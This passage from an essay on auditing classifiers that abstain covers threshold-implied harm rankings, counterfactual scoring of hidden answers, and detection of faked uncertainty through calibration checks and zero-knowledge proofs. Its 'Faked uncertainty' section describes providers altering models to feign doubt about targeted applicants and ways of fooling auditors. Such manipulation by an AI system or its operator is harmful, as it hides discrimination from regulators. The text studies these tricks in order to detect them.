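Finally, the system must apply one consistent rule. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) shows how a common kind of rule fails to do this. Some systems read several documents and state a conclusion once enough of them support it. In Wu's example, a conclusion has a 20% chance of being true before any documents are read. Each document supports it 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If two out of three documents support the conclusion, its probability is about 39%. If two out of six do, it is about 0.1%, because four documents have failed to support it. A rule that requires two supporting documents would state the conclusion in both cases. Stating it in the first case makes sense if omitting a true conclusion is at least 1.6 times as bad as stating a false one. In the second case, the ratio would have to be about 800, so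 no single ranking of harms describes the rule well.

Auditors can estimate the threshold separately for each group, as Laidlaw and Russell suggest. If the age service used 0.2 in one country and 0.35 in another, the ratios would be 4 and about 1.9. The company may be giving less importance to protecting minors in the second country, or its scores may be calibrated differently there. The auditor has to rule out the second explanation before accusing the company.

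Even a precise estimate gives only an "as if" ranking, because the calculation assumes that the decisions minimise some expected loss. The real reason for the threshold may be different. The company may have kept a supplier's default, or set 0.2 because its support staff could not handle more complaints, without ever comparing the two harms. Once the auditor has published the ratio, however, the company, parents and adult users can each say whether they accept a ratio of four.

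### The answers nobody sees

When the clinic's software sends a letter to the nurse, nobody finds out which category the model would have chosen. That hidden answer matters if the nurse is unavailable and the system has to use it after all, as when a car asks an inattentive driver to take over. It also matters for judging whether the abstention was necessary. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats hidden answers as missing data, much as a statistician would treat skipped survey questions.

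They want to estimate a classifier's counterfactual score, the average score it would have had if it had not been allowed to abstain. In an example adapted from theirs, two classifiers each receive 50 easy inputs and 50 hard ones. Both get every easy input right and abstain on 40 of the hard ones, picked at random. Of the ten hard inputs each one answers, classifier A gets eight right and classifier B six. A is therefore right on 97% of the inputs it answers, and B on 93%. But the ten hard inputs each one answers represent all 50, so each should count five times. This gives A a counterfactual score of (50 + 5 × 8)/100, or 90%, and B a score of 80%.

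An older measure, from *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, would rank B above A, because withholding an answer that would have been wrong counts in a system's favour. This ranking is reasonable if nobody will ever use the withheld answers. A hospital that might need them when its radiologist is also unsure should prefer A.

Real inputs do not divide neatly into easy and hard, so Choe and colleagues use a more general estimator:

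$$\text{estimated score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left( m_i + \frac{a_i}{r_i}\,(s_i - m_i) \right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs. For input $i$, $a_i$ is 1 if the classifier answered and 0 if it abstained, and $s_i$ is the score of its answer. The auditor uses the visible results to estimate $r_i$, the probability that the classifier answers an input like $i$, and $m_i$, the score that an answer would probably get. The estimator starts from the predicted scores and corrects them using the scores of the answers the classifier gave. It gives an answer more weight if the classifier usually abstains on similar inputs.

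Suppose the auditor wrongly expects classifier A to get 90% of the hard inputs right. The predicted scores then average 95%. The auditor expected nine of the ten visible hard answers to be right but sees eight, a shortfall of one. Multiplying this shortfall by five gives a correction of five points, which lowers the estimate to the correct 90%. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust, because a good estimate of either quantity can make up for a poor estimate of the other.

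Choe and colleagues tested the doubly robust method on 1,000 simulated comparisons. With flexible models for the two estimated quantities, its 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference between the classifiers about 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals based only on predicted scores missed it at least 64% of the time. But with simple linear models, the doubly robust intervals missed it nearly every time, because neither estimate was good.

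### Revealing an agreed share of hidden answers

The method depends on two conditions. The evaluation data must be independent of the training data, which a hospital can arrange by using its own patients' records. The second condition, called positivity, is much harder to meet. For some number $\epsilon$ above zero, every possible input must satisfy

$$r(x) \ge \epsilon$$

where $r(x)$ is the probability that the classifier answers input $x$. The classifier must therefore have at least a small chance of answering every input. Most systems with a threshold break this condition, because they abstain on every input that scores below it. The auditor then has no visible answers from that region, and the classifier could be arbitrarily bad there.

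Choe and colleagues conclude that this needs a change of policy, with regulators requiring vendors to give evaluators a version that reveals the hidden answer in at least an agreed share of abstentions. Vendors would not have to disclose the model itself. Choe and colleagues are also concerned that companies could use abstention to limit their liability. They cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, and say the system handed control to the driver seconds before the crash in 16 incidents. Such handovers could improve a company's safety figures only if the company did not count the crashes that followed.

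The agreed share has to be large enough to show how often the hidden answers are right. If a system abstains 2,000 times and reveals 5% of the hidden answers, the auditor sees 100. If 80 of those are right, the estimated accuracy is 80%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. For a group with 60 abstentions, a 5% share is only three answers, so small groups need a much larger share. The system should show these answers only to the auditor, since there may be a good reason to withhold them from everyone else.

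An auditor can also use the hidden answers to check whether deferring improved decisions. If the nurse places 90% of deferred letters correctly and the model would have placed 80%, the clinic gains ten correct decisions per 100 deferred letters, but deferring adds delay and takes the nurse's time. If the model would have placed 92% correctly, deferring made decisions slightly worse as well as slower.

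An auditor can check the answer that a fallback replaced only if the right answer is known. A lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid, so it cannot check the model's prediction about that person. The lender could approve a few such applicants at random to find out, but it would lose money on some of them.

An audit also goes out of date quickly, because letters, staff and software change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) recommends learning from finance and healthcare, where organisations monitor systems continuously. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval is meant for a single look at the data, so an auditor who looks every week until the result seems clear will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Choe and colleagues also describe a sequence of wider intervals that stay approximately valid, in large samples, however often the auditor looks.

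### Faked uncertainty

Everything so far assumes that the system's uncertainty is genuine. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) shows that a dishonest provider can make a model appear uncertain about chosen people without making its predictions about them less accurate. A lender could use this to send unwanted applicants into slow reviews until they gave up. Regulators would see few outright refusals and a plausible excuse for the delays.

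A test of accuracy would not expose the lender, but a test of calibration might. If a model says it is 60% sure about certain applicants and turns out to be right about 94% of them, its stated doubt is false. The auditor runs the model on a reference dataset with known answers and sorts the predictions into $M$ bands by confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

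where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in band $m$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the band's accuracy and average confidence. Rabanser and colleagues compared honest models with versions they had altered to fake uncertainty:

| Data | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy, honest → altered | ECE, honest → altered | Error in the affected band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 0.9% → 2.9% | 11.4% |
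| Incomes | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 1.1% → 2.3% | 9.2% |
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 6.6% → 18.2% | 58.5% |
| Faces, sorted by age | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 6.7% → 17.3% | 32.9% |

Altering the models hardly changed their accuracy but at least doubled their expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor still has to choose a tolerance, which is difficult. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might allow an ECE of 1% to 3%, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. At 3%, the altered loan and income models would pass, and the unaltered image models would fail. Averaging hides a large error that affects few people, so Rabanser and colleagues' procedure checks each band separately. To set a tolerance for single bands, an auditor would first have to measure how large these errors usually are in unaltered models.

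### Proving where the scores came from

A dishonest provider could also run the test on a different, honest model. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party proves a statement about secret information without revealing the information. The procedure works as follows:

1. The provider commits to its model. This is like putting it in a sealed envelope, because the provider can no longer change the model but the auditor cannot see it.
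2. For every case in the reference dataset, the provider computes the model's probabilities and proves that they came from the committed model.
3. The protocol assigns each prediction to a confidence band and adds up the confidence and accuracy in each band, while keeping the individual values hidden.
4. It compares the calibration error in every band with the auditor's tolerance and reveals only whether all of them passed.

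The provider must also use the committed model when it serves customers. An auditor could check this by asking for a proof of the score in particular disputed decisions.

The procedure is practical for small models. On a laptop, the loan model took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per case, so a reference set of 9,000 applicants would take about an hour and 25 gigabytes. For the face model, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per picture. Its reference set of 4,741 pictures would take about 18 days and 6 terabytes, so an auditor would need a smaller set or many computers.

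The reference data must include the people the provider targeted. Detection became much less reliable when the researchers removed those people from the data, and an auditor may not know in advance whom to include. A regulator who suspects discrimination against young applicants with poor credit should collect enough of their cases to check calibration for them separately. Otherwise, overconfident predictions about other people in the same confidence band could offset the falsely low confidence in predictions about these applicants.

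A failed check does not prove dishonesty either, because models also become miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat failure as a reason to investigate further. An accidental error harms the patient or applicant as much as a deliberate one of the same size, so the provider should correct it either way.

A system can pass a calibration check and still abstain on the wrong cases. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a model ranks its predictions. If 80% of applicants repay and a model gives every applicant an 80% chance of repaying, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores provide no basis for deciding whose case needs a review.

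### An evaluation without the doubtful cases

Honest developers sometimes make an audit impossible by leaving the important cases out of the evaluation data. Wu, of the software company Atlassian, reports an example from a system already in use. A language model reads the records of a completed sales deal one by one and suggests why the deal succeeded or failed. The software combines these suggestions and states a reason only if its support reaches a fixed threshold that the developers set by hand, and otherwise it abstains.

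The developers had 1,000 labelled deals. They filtered out unsuitable ones, including every deal correctly labelled as having a reason nobody could determine. They used 129 of the remaining 162 for calibration and 33 for evaluation. On those 33 deals, 77% of the reasons the recommended version gave were correct. But abstaining was not the right response to any of them, so the evaluation could not measure whether the system abstains when it should.

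Adding deals with no determinable reason could have greatly lowered the headline figure of 77% correct reasons or left it unchanged, and the published results are compatible with both outcomes. Suppose the developers had added 33 such deals. If the system had invented reasons for them as often as it gave reasons for the others, every added reason would have been wrong, and the figure would have fallen to about 39%. If it had abstained on all of them, the figure would have stayed at 77%.

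Wu deserves credit for explaining this openly and making no claim about how well the abstention works. The system flags risks on deals that belong to identifiable employees, so an invented reason for a lost deal could damage someone's reputation at work. To settle how well the abstention works, Wu proposes that the developers restore the excluded deals, count "not determinable" as a possible correct answer, and compare the system with one that abstains equally often but at random. If the system does no better than random abstention, its fallback only reduces the number of answers.

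Other developers could easily make the same mistake, because removing cases without a clear answer looks like ordinary data cleaning. An auditor should ask for the number of excluded cases and the reason for each exclusion before looking at any accuracy figure.

### What a published fallback record should contain

A log of individual decisions contains private information, so the public needs a separate summary. The clinic's record might look like this, with invented figures:

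| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The software's highest probability is below 80%, or it finds fewer than 20 readable words |
| Action | A nurse reads the letter within two days |
| If the action fails | After two days, the software alerts a doctor and holds an urgent appointment |
| Implied ranking of harms | A check by the nurse is a fifth as bad as a wrong booking |
| Responsibility | The clinical director chose the threshold, and the record gives her reasons |
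| Calibration | Of letters scored between 75% and 85%, the software placed 78% correctly |
| Tests | 300 urgent letters of each of six unfamiliar kinds, with the failures for each kind |
| Excluded cases | 18 duplicate letters |
| Results by group | Abstentions, waiting times and final outcomes by language, age and sex |
| Unresolved cases | 42 letters that nobody opened, 40 of them not in English |
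| Hidden answers | In a sample of 60 deferred letters, the software would have placed 39 correctly and the nurse placed 57 |
| How to object | The clinic tells patients about the delay and gives them a number to call |
| Changes | The date and reason for every new model, threshold or action |

Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 80% corresponds to an abstention cost of 0.2, which gives the ranking in the fourth row. The clinic can calculate that cost from the threshold even if nobody there has thought about costs, and then decide whether it agrees with the ranking.

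Organisations sometimes refuse to publish a threshold because people might exploit it. This is a good reason for an age-prediction service to keep some of its signals secret, since a teenager who knew them could imitate an adult. It is a weaker reason for hiding the threshold itself, because users cannot see their own scores. It is weaker still for British police searches, because a suspect cannot easily adjust their face to score just below the threshold. Where secrecy is justified, the organisation can give the full record to an independent auditor and publish everything except the secret parts. The clinic should likewise give figures for very small groups only to the auditor, because a published table that lists one unopened letter in Icelandic could identify the patient.
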